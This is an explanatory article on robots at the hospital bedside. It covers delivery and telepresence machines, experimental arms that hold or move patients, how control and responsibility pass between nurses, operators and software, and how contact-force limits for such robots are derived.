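# Robots at the hospital bedside: human oversight, handover and accountability

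## What do robots do at the hospital bedside today?

A bedside robot is a machine that senses, moves and acts in a hospital patient's room. Many bedside robots never touch the patient. They bring gloves and linen, ask patients how bad their pain is, or let a physician see and speak to the patient remotely. A contact robot touches, holds or moves the patient's body. With either kind, a nurse stays in charge of the care. Most of the hard questions about these machines arise because the nurse is accountable for a patient whom a machine is partly handling, often while her hands and eyes are busy with something else.

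Hospitals want such machines to reduce how much their staff walk and lift. Nurses spend about 15 per cent of their working time on logistics, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026), a press release from the partners in a German ward-robot project. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024) points out that moving people between bed, wheelchair and toilet strains carers' backs and drives some out of the job. So far, hospitals have used robots mainly for the walking.

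Researchers often sort robots by how closely they share space with staff. *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ait Ameur, Yang and Zhang, 2025) uses four levels. In coexistence, the robot and the worker keep to separate areas, as with a dispensing machine in a closed part of a pharmacy. In synchronisation, they use the same room at different times. For example, staff clean a room and leave, and a robot then disinfects it with ultraviolet light. In cooperation, they share the space at the same time but do separate tasks, and in collaboration they do one task together. This scheme leaves out the patient. Whether a robot physically acts on the patient's body matters far more to the patient, so contact is a better way to sort bedside robots.

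### Robots that deliver

Delivery robots are the only kind that hospitals themselves report using routinely. The best-documented example is Moxi, a wheeled robot from the Texan company Diligent Robotics. In CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* (February 2026), Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles reported having three Moxis for 900 beds, and Rochester Regional Health in New York State reported having eight for 528. David Marshall, chief nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai, described the division of work there as "Robots touch things and people touch people." The hospital's robots move linen and fetch medication and patients' belongings. They also stop at patients' rooms to drop off toiletries and pick up laboratory samples.

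Diligent Robotics (2026), which makes the Moxi delivery robot, claims five years of operation in more than 25 hospitals. In August it began to roll out a second version, Moxi 2.0, to customers including Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The company says the new robot can work up to 18 hours a day and perceives its surroundings 10 to 15 times as fast as the first version, which it concedes often had to move cautiously in crowded corridors. PYMNTS reports that Serve Robotics, which owns Diligent, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year in revenue from each hospital with Moxi. The same article mentions two other delivery fleets, one from Relay Robotics at a Florida hospital and one from Arrive AI at Hancock Health in Indiana, where a medical assistant used to walk specimens to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day.

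Neura Robotics, a German company, entered the field on 30 September 2026. *Neura bietet nun auch Roboter fürs Gesundheitswesen* (Christa, 2026) describes its first hospital product as an autonomous vehicle for moving empty beds and sterile goods. The vehicle does not move patients. Neura, which sells it, projects that one machine doing this work can give staff back more than 1,300 hours a year. Rovex Technologies, a start-up founded by an emergency physician, wants to move patients as well. In May 2026 The Robot Report described its system as an autonomous hospital bed and its trial in Florida as the first pilot.

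As of November 2026, the company pi4_robotics and the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation are still developing a hospital version of the service robot Workerbot9 for the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. pi4_robotics already builds Workerbot9 in series, but the partners are adding a gripper arm, more sensors and new software for hospital work. pi4_robotics' *Deep Tech Robotics Finalist* (2024) gave an initial target of 1,200 service robots a year, for shops, reception desks, security work and nursing assistance. The hospital version is meant to open doors and drawers, check by camera whether a room is short of gloves or dressings, and restock it. Müller reports in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* that, between errands, it is also meant to read stories to patients and measure heart and breathing rate without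 contact. The partners have interviewed nurses and made nine observation visits to wards.

The partners themselves say that only a few robots work permanently in hospitals. They attribute this partly to cost, because a machine that can do only one job stands idle for much of the day. The trade report *Nachts übernehmen Roboter* (2026) adds that robot projects in German clinics often take years.

### Robots that talk, look and listen

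A second group of robots comes closer to patients but still does not touch them. In Milan, the Maugeri hospital is trying out Alter-Ego, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall on two wheels, in a department for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves that control the muscles. The Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia (IIT) and the University of Pisa developed the robot. IIT says the stiffness of the robot's arms can vary so that they move safely near people. A clinician with a visor and a joystick can see through the robot's cameras, speak through it and use its hands. IIT also lists tasks the robot can do semi-autonomously or autonomously, such as welcoming patients, guiding them through the building and asking them to rate their pain.

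In its first months on the ward, the robot did less than it can do in principle. The Straits Times' *'Alter-Ego'*, an agency report from June 2026, describes a trial that began in April, with an operator controlling the robot remotely. A 31-year-old patient in a wheelchair entered his pain level on the robot's chest screen, and the value went straight to the ward's nurses. At the time of the report, the team planned to let the robot work autonomously from July.

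The neurologist Rachele Piras says in Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains, à la rencontre des patients* (2026) that carers at Maugeri still handle every activity involving contact with the patient. Nobody has considered letting Alter-Ego hand out tablets either. Her reason is that nurses check on patients while giving out medicine, and that check would be lost if a robot delivered the tablets.

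The Dr. von Hauner Children's Hospital in Munich is testing whether a robot can make some of those observations. Children with a mild concussion stay on the ward for 24 to 48 hours. Nurses check their pupils, heart rate, speech and movement, hourly at first, and each check takes five to ten minutes. LMU's *Helga the Robot in Trial Operation on the Children's Ward* (2026) describes a prototype that attempts the same checks by camera, screen and voice. Helga has the body of a restaurant serving robot and a purpose-built head with sensors. A doctoral researcher is following about 120 patients and comparing the robot's measurements with those of the staff. Jan Gödeke, who leads the project, thinks that listening and observing are suitable tasks for a machine, but that examining a body by hand is harder to delegate.

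Work at Würzburg's university hospital is at an earlier stage. A robot dog there, HELIA, is learning to talk with the skin clinic's staff, and in January 2026 it still moved only by remote control, according to the University of Würzburg's *Robot dog to support dermatological clinic staff* (2026).

### Robots that hold or move the patient

Contact robots are meant for jobs that tie up a nurse's arms or require a second nurse, such as holding up a limb, keeping a patient on one side while someone washes their back, or exercising the legs of a person who cannot get up. Robot arms for holding are mainly known from research, including an experiment on keeping a patient on one side, and it is uncertain whether any ward relies on one daily. For leg exercise, the European Innovation Council lists Reactive Robotics, a German firm developing a robotic system for very early mobilisation, in which intensive-care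 patients start to move while still in bed. The listing describes what the firm is developing and is not evidence of routine use.

Lifting a whole person is the oldest goal for bedside robots and the one least achieved on wards. From 2009 onwards, the Japanese research institute RIKEN built a series of lifting robots called RIBA, RIBA II and ROBEAR. A robot that carries a person in its arms needs strong motors, and a wide, heavy base to keep it from tipping over. ROBEAR weighed 140 kilograms and measured 80 by 80 centimetres, which is wider than the 60 centimetres that Benallegue and colleagues give for a typical doorway.

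RHP Friends, a 54-kilogram humanoid robot, moves patients by pushing a commercial lifting device that human carers already use for people of up to 100 kilograms. The device bears the patient's weight, so the robot only has to push and steer. The weight still makes the device much harder to push and turn, so the robot's developers measured the necessary forces beforehand with various people. The patient's body also blocks most of the robot's view, so the robot works out its position from the bed. The developers fitted an extra handrail to keep the robot's arm away from the patient's face when it lets go.

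Benallegue and colleagues showed the transfer three times a day for three days at a robot exhibition in 2023, and they call this real-world validation. That term is too strong, because an exhibition is a test of whether the robot works repeatedly in front of a crowd, not of whether it works with people who have a drip in one arm or a fresh wound. The ward trials that followed in Milan and Munich in 2026 have kept their robots from touching patients.

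The case for persisting with patient-handling robots is that they could reduce physical strain on nurses. A review by Ait Ameur and colleagues cites an earlier study in which one such system cut the nurse's peak force by 51 per cent, twisting of the trunk by 87 per cent and spinal muscle activity by 55 per cent. The review does not report who took part in the study, and the figures measure only strain on the nurse, so they don't show how the patient fared.

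### Who is involved, and who is directing the robot

This invented example illustrates the terms used here. A man needs the dressing changed on a wound on the underside of his calf. The bedside nurse, who is the nurse physically present and responsible for his care at that moment, needs both hands for the wound. A robot arm with a padded cradle holds up his leg, which a second nurse would normally do. A physician comes in to look at the wound, a trainee is watching, and the man's daughter is also in the room.

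People who are not at the bedside also affect what happens there. A remote operator, who commands the robot from outside the room, may be able to move its arm. Benallegue and colleagues imagine several hospitals sharing a pool of operators, some of whom work from home. The hospital bought the robot, decided how many nurses would be on duty and wrote the rules for its use. The manufacturer designed the arm and its software.

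The arm can raise the leg in four control modes, that is, four ways of directing it:

- By hand: the nurse takes hold of the cradle and guides it up, and the motors follow her.
- By remote control: the operator raises it with a joystick while watching a camera picture.
- By approved plan: the robot displays a proposed movement, say twenty centimetres up and ten minutes of holding, and carries it out once the nurse has agreed.
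- By its own program under supervision: the robot decides on small corrections as the leg sags, and the nurse watches and can step in.

The leg may end up at the same height whichever mode is active, so a person who walks in late cannot tell the mode from the leg's position. A nurse might think the arm is under hand guidance and will stay where she leaves it, when it is actually following a plan and will start to lower the leg onto her instruments once the ten minutes are over. This false belief about the mode is called mode confusion.

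The authorised operator is the person whose commands the robot may currently carry out, for a stated task and time. In the invented case, the nurse, the physician, the trainee, the daughter, the remote operator and the patient might all give the arm commands. RHP Friends gives a real example of how designers have settled part of this question. A person switches the robot between its own program and remote control on request, and the request can come from someone watching through a surveillance system or from the patient by voice. The design does not depend on a bedside nurse, because one of its purposes was to spare a carer from attending every incident.

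### What changes hands

"Handover" can refer to three separate events in this room. A control handover passes command of the robot between people, or between a person and the robot's program, as when the remote operator stops steering and the nurse takes over. A load transfer passes physical weight, as when the nurse lowers the man's leg into the cradle and when she takes it back. A shift handover passes responsibility for a patient, and information about them, from one clinician to the next, as when the early nurse goes home at two o'clock and tells the late nurse about the wound, the pain relief and, ideally, the robot.

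Command of the robot arm, the weight of the leg and responsibility for the patient can pass to a nurse at different times. She can take command of the arm while it still carries the whole leg. She can also be holding the full weight while an operator outside still commands the arm, and a movement that the operator considers harmless may then pull the leg out of her grip. If the shift changes during the dressing, the nurse on the late shift becomes responsible for a man whose leg is in a machine she did not set up.

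Three further terms describe the duties involved if the leg falls. Responsibility is the duty to do a particular task, such as the bedside nurse's duty to do the dressing. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what was done, and it can extend to the physician who gave an instruction or the manager who left the nurse without a colleague. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it may fall on a hospital, or on a manufacturer that had nobody in the room.

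## How does a robot hold a patient while a nurse works?

Nurses turn bedridden patients onto one side at least once a day to wash the back or change the sheet. Some patients can hold the position themselves. For the others, nurses learn to use cushions or call a colleague, but cushions are often missing or impractical and colleagues are often busy. Many nurses therefore hold the patient with one hand and wash with the other, leaning over the bed.

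Researchers in Oldenburg, Germany, tested whether a robot arm could hold a patient instead, in an experiment published in 2023. One nurse washed the back of a manikin while a second nurse, at a remote screen, commanded the arm that held the manikin on its side. The team knew of no comparable published experiment. They worked in a replica of an intensive-care room because safety and infrastructure ruled out a hospital or nursing home at that stage.

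### The washing, step by step

The researchers divided the job into seven phases, two of which exist only because of the robot.

1. The bedside nurse speaks to the patient, uncovers them and gets the washing things ready.
2. She turns the manikin onto its side by hand. The robot takes no part in the turning.
3. She goes on holding the manikin while she and the remote nurse agree, over a video link, where the arm should touch it. The remote nurse sends the arm there and corrects the position if necessary.
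4. The bedside nurse lets go and washes the back with both hands free.
5. She takes hold of the manikin again and asks for the arm's release. The remote nurse sends the arm back to its parked position.
6. The bedside nurse turns the manikin onto its back.
7. She covers it and clears up.

The two load transfers happen in the third and fifth phases. In each, the nurse and the arm both hold the body for a while, so it is never unsupported during the transfer. The arm gives no signal that it has taken the weight, so the nurses had to tell by feel. One trainee described checking "Is it holding?" before taking her hands away.

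### How the arm finds the body and holds it

The robot was a Panda, a seven-jointed arm made by Franka Emika, on a movable base across the bed from the nurse. Depth cameras at the head of the bed and on the ceiling, two in all, measured the distance to each point in view. Tracking software located the manikin's hip, the joint it detects most reliably. It then modelled the body as a cylinder with an oval cross-section, centred on the hip, as wide as the shoulders and as thick as the body's height above the mattress.

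The researchers fitted a plastic tube, 33 centimetres long and 11 centimetres thick, to the end of the arm in place of a hand, and the arm leaned its last two segments against the body. With two points of contact, the arm can stop the body from tipping in either direction, and it needs less force at each point. Software calculated the arm's pose, which is harder with two points of contact because both segments have to lie flat against the body at once. The remote nurse only had to drag a marker up or down the length of the body on a three-dimensional picture of the bed. For each position, she saw a semi-transparent preview of the arm's pose, and she pressed Enter to accept one.

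This is control by approved plan, as defined earlier, and the remote operator gives the approval. The researchers kept a person in this role because where a machine may touch a patient depends on things like surgical wounds, pressure ulcers and pain. The oval cylinder doesn't include this information, so the two nurses had to supply it by talking to each other.

After the command, the arm moved by itself. It swung in about three seconds to a pose 10 degrees short of the target, then turned one joint for about a second until it touched the manikin. From then on it behaved like a stiff spring, holding its position but giving a little when pushed.

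Sensors in every joint measured the load on the arm. The researchers limited the force to 20 newtons (roughly the weight of two kilograms) while the arm moved, and to 110 newtons (about eleven kilograms) while it held. These limits are maximums and don't show how hard the arm actually pressed on the manikin. The arm switched to the higher limit at the pose 10 degrees short of the target, so it first touched the body under that limit. A member of the research team stood ready at an emergency stop button throughout.

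The researchers give a separate limit of "25 N" for rotation, but newtons measure a straight push and turning force is measured in newton metres, so they probably meant 25 newton metres. They also describe 110 newtons as the value for the hip in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. But *Towards Physical Human-Robot Interaction using Force Support for Nursing Care Bed Activities*, a 2020 paper from the same city by Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues, reproduces different limits from that specification: 65 newtons for the face, 110 for the abdomen and 180 for the pelvis. If the arm was touching the pelvis, the 110-newton limit was stricter than it had to be.

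The larger problem is that the specification's values are for collisions between robots and workers. Kowalski and colleagues point out that nobody had yet set values for a robot that deliberately presses on a person, so developers borrow the collision values for the time being. As discussed in the next section, a push that a healthy worker tolerates for an instant may be too much for a patient's skin if it lasts several minutes.

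### What changed for the nurses

Sixteen nurses and nursing students aged 21 to 54 took part, with an average of seven years' experience. Eleven worked in hospitals, four in nursing homes and one in home care. They worked in pairs and swapped roles, so each person both washed the manikin and operated the robot arm. Everyone washed the manikin without the robot first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

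The researchers graded the nurses' posture during the washing. On a standard scale from 1 (a harmless posture) to 4 (one that needs correcting at once), the average fell from 1.84 without the robot to 1.62 with it, an improvement of about 12 per cent. They also used motion sensors to score 25 directions of joint movement, of which eight got better, four got worse and thirteen showed no clear difference.

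The largest improvement was in the left shoulder, where the score for vertical rotation improved by about 24 per cent because the nurses no longer had to stretch that arm out to hold the manikin. Scores for sideways bending and twisting of the lower back each improved by about 15 per cent, but the score for forward bending did not improve. The left elbow's score for bending worsened most, by about 26 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the nurses now working with both arms bent over the bed. They attribute two other deteriorations, both at the hips, to a sensor that slipped. The study's published summary gives 26.13 per cent as the largest improvement in posture, but in the detailed results that figure is the elbow's deterioration.

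These percentages all describe joint angles. They suggest less strain, and several nurses said they felt less, but the researchers did not measure the load on anyone's spine. With 25 comparisons, one or two of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The job took longer with the robot, averaging 4 minutes 39 seconds from preparation to covering up again, compared with 2 minutes 29 seconds without it. The washing took about as long either way, and the extra time went on agreeing on a contact point and moving the arm. Putting the arm in place took 115 seconds on average and removing it took 48, though times varied widely between pairs. All the nurses were using the system for the first time, so practice would probably make them faster, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

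The remote control scored 61.7 out of 100 on a common usability questionnaire, a result the researchers class as acceptable but in need of improvement. Some nurses wanted to adjust the arm's pose by hand as well as slide it along the body. On seven-point scales, the typical nurse rated the robot 6 for helpfulness but only 4 for how fluent and natural the cooperation felt.

Before meeting the robot, the group had leaned towards a negative view of robots. Afterwards, the nurses answered ten questions about trust and averaged 30.5 on a scale from 10 to 50. The researchers compare this favourably with 25, which marks low trust in factory work. The average is also close to the scale's midpoint of 30, so it is fair to say that the nurses had some trust in the robot after one try. They trusted the arm's reliability more than its speed and movement.

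### What a manikin cannot show

The manikin was 1.83 metres tall and weighed 79 kilograms. It had no sore skin or drip, and it could not flinch, cough, grip the bed rail or ask the nurse to stop. The experiment therefore shows that the arm can keep a heavy, passive body on its side for a few minutes and that nurses can operate it after a short introduction, but not whether a patient would be safe or comfortable.

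Twelve of the sixteen participants lay down in the bed afterwards and let the arm hold them. Their comments were mostly favourable, but they were healthy adults who knew how the machine worked. All of the study's evidence on the patient's point of view comes from nurses imagining it.

Testing with a manikin may also exaggerate how much a robot helps the nurse. Kowalski and colleagues had a carer stand on a force plate and turn an 80.5-kilogram person and an 80-kilogram manikin, five times each. The average force was 1.28 times as high with the manikin when she turned it towards herself, and 2.74 times as high when she turned it away. They attribute the difference to the manikin's stiffness. They tested only turning, not holding, and with only one living person. But if a manikin is also harder to hold, a robot that takes over the holding will seem more useful in the laboratory than it would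 be on a ward.

The researchers compared the robot with one nurse holding the patient with one hand, which is common practice but the worst of the available methods. They did not test it against a positioning cushion or a second nurse.

### The nurses' two objections

An emergency care nurse asked where the person at the remote screen would come from. If it had to be a nurse, she expected colleagues to say that nurse should be working at the bedside. By contrast, a long-term care nurse thought the robot could replace one of two people.

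By a rough calculation, the robot takes more staff time than a second nurse at the bedside. Two nurses working together for two and a half minutes use about five minutes of staff time. The robot version used more than four and a half minutes of the bedside nurse's time, plus nearly three minutes in which the remote nurse was attaching or removing the arm, for a total of more than seven. A hospital would save staff only if the work became much faster, or if the remote nurse could help in several rooms and was available when needed in each. Sparing nurses' backs may still be worth the extra minutes.

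The second objection was that nurses at the bedside could not predict the arm's path, so they did not know where to stand or which side to tell the patient to expect it from. A trainee said that when others control the robot, "you can't really give the patient a proper warning". She was thinking of an older patient with failing memory, who might panic as the arm approached. The preview on the remote screen would not have solved this, because it showed the arm's final pose but not its path.

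The objection is strong because it applies even when the arm works correctly. Nurses ordinarily warn patients before touching them, and here the person beside the patient lacked the information to do so. Showing her the same preview, with the path drawn in, would be a modest change to the software. Letting her command the arm herself would be a bigger change. The Oldenburg researchers suggest something close to this. They think their results support automating the simple cases so that no second person is needed.

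One comment from the interviews complicates that plan. A nurse said she felt able to trust the arm from the remote screen because her colleague was standing next to it and could intervene, so her trust in the system was partly trust in the other nurse.

### Other ways to divide the decisions

Two other German projects and an American software system each divide the decisions differently. PfleKoRo, from Aachen, is a leg-holding robot that responds to spoken commands. AdaMeKoR attached a robot arm to a motorised bed. Manip4Care, the American software, plans the movement of a limb automatically.

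| System | Who or what chooses the point of contact | Who or what starts the movement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg back-washing arm | The remote nurse, in agreement with the bedside nurse; software sets the arm's pose | The remote nurse, when the bedside nurse asks | 16 nurses and a manikin |
| PfleKoRo | Camera and software, with adjustment by the nurse among the requirements | The bedside nurse, by voice | Focus groups, interviews and a survey |
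| AdaMeKoR | The developers and movement trainers, in advance | A human operator, stage by stage | 21 nurses and a manikin |
| Manip4Care | Software | Software, once it has a target position | Simulation and a mannequin's arm |

**PfleKoRo** is meant for cases like the invented example of the man with the calf wound. A nurse who wants to change a dressing says "PfleKo: Lift leg!", the system uses a camera to find where to hold the leg, and the arm keeps it up while she works. Madi, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *User-centered requests for an assistive robotic system in direct nursing care*, describe the prototype as a medical robot arm on a motorised cart, which only qualified nurses may operate. There is no remote operator, and the nurse knows when the arm will start because she gives the command.

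Choosing where the robot should hold the leg was harder. In 2021 the team asked 16 nurses, four patients and four relatives what they wanted from the robot, and nobody could name exact points where it should hold a leg. One nurse suggested the hollow of the knee and below the heel, while another objected that "you can't hold every patient in the same place". Nurses evidently adjust their grip as they go, by feel and by watching the patient's face, which is hard to specify for an engineer.

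The nurses could describe a good hold in general terms. It should be broad and soft, with no pressure concentrated at a single point, and the lifting should be slow and stay within the patient's own range of movement. Some nurses imagined slings, others padded shells in several sizes. The team turned these wishes into 46 technical requirements, including a contact surface at body temperature that the nurse can readjust during the task.

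Voice control was the most popular way to give commands, since it leaves both hands free. The nurses also saw problems with it, because the robot might react to ordinary conversation in the room and many nurses in Germany speak German as a second language. They wanted short commands and a spoken confirmation before the arm moves. Madi and colleagues collected requests and opinions but did not measure physical strain, so they have no figures to compare with Oldenburg's.

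**AdaMeKoR**, a project that ran from 2020 to 2023, does have such figures. One of its partners was DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. DFKI's *Adaptive multi-component robot system for care* describes the project's aim as an adaptable motorised bed with a robotic arm system, to help with physically stressful work such as moving heavier patients. The arm stands on the bed frame and can move along it. It pushes with a padded, palm-sized plate and never grasps, because the developers consider grasping unsuitable for patients.

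A small arm can also push a heavier load than it can lift. Kowalski and colleagues used the same model, which can lift only seven kilograms, to push an 80-kilogram manikin about ten centimetres across a bed, and it succeeded in all eight attempts.

In March 2022, 21 registered nurses used the AdaMeKoR arm to move a manikin from lying on its back to sitting on the edge of the bed. Before each round they took a short course in kinaesthetics, a method of moving patients in which carers pay attention to their own movement and the patient's. The arm supported the manikin's shoulder as the nurse turned it, steadied it while the nurse moved its legs, and then pushed from behind as it sat up. The developers had chosen the contact points with kinaesthetics trainers. The arm moved between fixed support points and yielded slightly under pressure, and a human operator triggered each stage.

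The nurses' exertion was lower with the robot by two measures, but the nurses themselves found the robot version more of a burden. Skin sensors recorded 24 per cent less activity in the left back muscles and 8 per cent less in the right while the manikin was sitting up. Two kinaesthetics trainers who watched the videos rated the nurses' exertion at 2.7 out of 10 with the robot and 3.9 without. The nurses' own total workload score was 21.2 out of 60 with the robot, against 16.4 for the usual method, though the physical part of the score hardly differed.

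Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. In some trials the arm moved too early for the nurse, and in others she started before it did. A nurse who has to keep pace with a machine may use her back less and still find the job more tiring. The muscle results come from 15 of the 21 nurses and exclude trials in which the cooperation failed, so they show how much the arm relieves a nurse when the two work together successfully. The manikin weighed 40 kilograms, about half as much as many adults, and the researchers think a heavier one would have shown a larger benefit. A separate experiment, in which 12 carers used the same kind of arm to turn a manikin from its back onto its side, also found lower peak forces.

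*Interdisciplinary Development and Reflection of a Robotic System for Nursing* (Behrens, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) brings together four of the project's studies, covering physical relief, users' experience with different forms of control, implementation and ethics. The University of Oldenburg lists a 2022 comparison of two forms of control, steering the arm through virtual reality and letting programmed rules guide it.

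**Manip4Care** goes furthest towards automation. Koh and Qureshi (2025), in *Manip4Care*, wrote software that grips a person's arm and moves it to a new position, for instance so that a second robot can wash the underside. It starts from a three-dimensional scan of the limb and looks for pairs of points on opposite sides, where a two-fingered gripper could squeeze without slipping. It discards the grips that the robot cannot reach and gives each of the others a score:

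S = αd − (1 − α)r

Here d is the distance from a reference position on the limb, r is how well the gripper lines up with a reference orientation, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The robot uses the grasp with the lowest score. The formula has no term for a bruise, a cannula or a painful elbow.

The software then plans a path. At every step, it calculates how the robot's next move would change the angles of the person's shoulder and elbow. If an angle would leave its permitted range, the software sets it to the limit and recalculates the robot's move to match. If the software finds no acceptable move, the robot waits. Koh and Qureshi do not include a step for a nurse to approve the grip or the path.

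In simulation, the robot brought the person's arm to its target within a minute in 97 of 100 trials with the person lying down and 92 of 100 with the person sitting. Washing covered about half of the target area when the robot moved the arm, compared with 5 per cent when the arm stayed still. Trials that reduced shoulder mobility to represent older people succeeded just as often. On average, the joints hardly ever left their permitted range, but some trials were much worse. In one simulated trial for sitting people aged 60 to 79, the shoulder turned about 28 degrees too far.

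In the small physical test, a robot moved a mannequin's arm from two starting positions. The mannequin's shoulder bends in only one direction, whereas a human shoulder moves in three. The software also assumes a grip that never slips, a limb without soft tissue and a person who does not move, so it cannot represent a patient who tenses her arm because the movement hurts. Koh and Qureshi plan to add soft skin and muscle forces.

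## Why can a movement that hits nothing still be wrong?

Planning software for robots usually looks for a quick movement that reaches the target without collisions. A nurse also cares whether the movement blocks her view of a wound, tugs at a drip or frightens the patient. In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) call these further limits socio-physical constraints, which come from bodies, space, comfort, dignity and the work itself. Their importance changes with the situation, so they are hard to write into software completely. The researchers argue from imagined scenarios, such as a robot arm holding up a limb during wound care, and report no measurements.

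*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 53 hours of observing nursing staff in a large teaching hospital in New England. A mechanical engineer made the observations in 16 sessions, mostly in 2023, in the emergency department, intensive care, the unit for patients before and after surgery, and a general ward. From her notes, the team identified 78 barriers to using robots and other technology, grouped into 20 themes: seven about people, four about surroundings, four about equipment and five about tasks. She saw few robots in use, so the team inferred most of the barriers from how nurses cope with ordinary equipment. She observed only day shifts, and the study did not include patients' views.

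The second study concerns PfleKoRo, the leg-holding robot from Aachen. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) held three online focus groups with 16 nurses and interviewed four intensive-care patients and four relatives. None of them had used the robot. The researchers had not planned to ask about physical safety, but the nurses raised it themselves. At the end, each nurse could name up to three most important issues, and safety came first with ten mentions.

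### What a collision check leaves out

**Injured or fragile body regions.** A grip that suits a healthy leg may be wrong for one with a skin graft or brittle bones. The PfleKoRo nurses feared skin lesions where the robot touches the patient, and fractures if a patient's muscles resist the movement. A robot can also push an arm past its range of motion without hitting anything, as happened in one of the Manip4Care simulations. *Haptic Shoulder for Rendering Biomechanically Accurate Joint Limits for Human-Robot Physical Interactions* (2024) lists dislocation and soft-tissue damage among the dangers a robot must take into account before it moves a person's body.

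When two nurses turn a patient, the helper can see the side of the body that her colleague can't, and tells her if there is a wound. One nurse pointed out that with a robot "the nursing professional can't see that, and the robot can't pass it on either". Even if the turn goes perfectly, a wound may go unnoticed. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about showering, which gives staff a chance to notice changes in the skin.

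The New England observer saw lines get tangled as a nurse moved a blood-pressure cuff to the other arm and an oxygen sensor to another finger. Tubes and lines are a problem for planning software because they are thin and flexible and move with the patient. If a drip line has 15 centimetres of slack and the robot raises the arm by 20, the cannula comes out even though the robot touches only the arm it is meant to lift.

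To place a cannula, a nurse puts on gloves, ties a tourniquet, assembles the needle, swabs the skin and inserts the needle. Many of these steps take two hands and fine movements. A robot could hold the patient's forearm at the right height and still block the space the nurse's hands need. Nurses do not put up with such obstacles for long. One emergency department in New England spent $23,000 on tethering its cables to stop people taking them, and within about 14 days staff had cut many of them loose with surgical shears. A nurse educator there explained that nurses put the patient first, even at the expense of other nurses.

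**Closeness to the face.** A patient lying on his back can't step away from a robot arm that swings past his head, as a standing worker could. The arm may fill most of what he sees, and it may pass over an oxygen mask or glasses. Grubert and colleagues give closeness to the face as one reason why a collision-free movement may be unacceptable, but they propose no minimum distance.

A nurse in the PfleKoRo groups expected that patients might be frightened "when there is suddenly such a device at his bedside". The participants were most concerned about people with cognitive illnesses and people unused to modern technology. Patients also do unexpected things, so a plan that was right when the robot set off can be wrong a few seconds later. In New England, a patient asked for a walker to get to the toilet, then asked for a wheelchair instead when halfway there.

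A slow, gentle lift can cause severe pain if the patient has a stiff hip or had an operation the day before. The pain also depends on posture and on when the patient last had a painkiller. The bedside nurse usually knows about the stiffness and the timing of the last dose, but a camera does not show them.

A movement that hits nothing can still expose a patient or threaten their dignity. In the Oldenburg experiment, back-washing took over two minutes longer with the robot, and a real patient would have spent much of that time undressed. The PfleKoRo participants wondered whether the robot's cameras would record intimate parts of the body. One nurse thought a patient might feel like an object of "mass processing", because people know robot arms mainly from car factories. One patient disliked the idea of "such a soulless being" making the movements, but another said she would not be afraid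 as long as a person was there.

All the New England units were cluttered and cramped. The observer saw a full rubbish bag left in a doorway, a glove on the floor, and spills. Drawings do not show these things. Bai and colleagues ran 14 weeks of workshops in which 22 participants, including hospital staff, designed robots for three kinds of clinic, first as storyboards, then in cardboard, then at full size. They argue that full-size models bring out discomfort and conflicts over space that people cannot fully perceive on paper.

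Georgadarellis and colleagues conclude that today's robots are best suited to background tasks, because bedside work involves interruptions and shifting priorities that robots cannot yet interpret reliably. The team based this judgement on watching nurses at one hospital and did not test a robot, but it agrees with the hands-off approach of the ward trials in Milan and Munich.

### Where the limits on force come from

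Contact force is the one socio-physical constraint for which engineers have published tables of numbers. The tables distinguish force from pressure. Force is the total push, and pressure is the force divided by the area it acts on:

p = F / A

The Oldenburg arm was allowed to hold with up to 110 newtons. That force exerts a pressure of about 1 newton per square centimetre when spread over a patch of 10 by 10 centimetres, but 55 newtons per square centimetre on a metal corner of 2 square centimetres. A broad, soft contact surface therefore protects the skin, but it doesn't reduce the total force, which still reaches the bones and joints.

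The tables also distinguish brief contact from sustained contact. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for industrial robots that the Oldenburg team used, counts a contact shorter than half a second as brief. The permitted values for brief contact are at least twice as high because tissue tolerates a short load better, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, which reviews how engineers derive these limits.

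The values for sustained contact come partly from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that this experiment supplied only the pressure limits, which apply when a fairly sharp part of a robot clamps the body. The limits for impacts and blunt contact were estimated from older literature and are preliminary under the specification. Zanella and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization adopted the limits unchanged when it revised its main standard for industrial robot systems in 2025.

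To replace the estimates with measurements, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For sustained contact, a machine pushed a small metal block or a foam disc into the body at one millimetre per second. As soon as the pressure became slightly painful, the volunteer fully pressed a handheld switch and the machine sprang back. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles beforehand. Men and women had different thresholds in some parts of the body. The physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions.

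Engineers then have to turn a force limit into something a robot can obey, such as a maximum speed. The usual calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. The highest permitted speed at the moment of contact is

v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the tissue, m_R the mass of the robot that takes part in the impact and m_H the corresponding mass of the body part. A lighter robot may move faster, and so may a robot that touches softer tissue.

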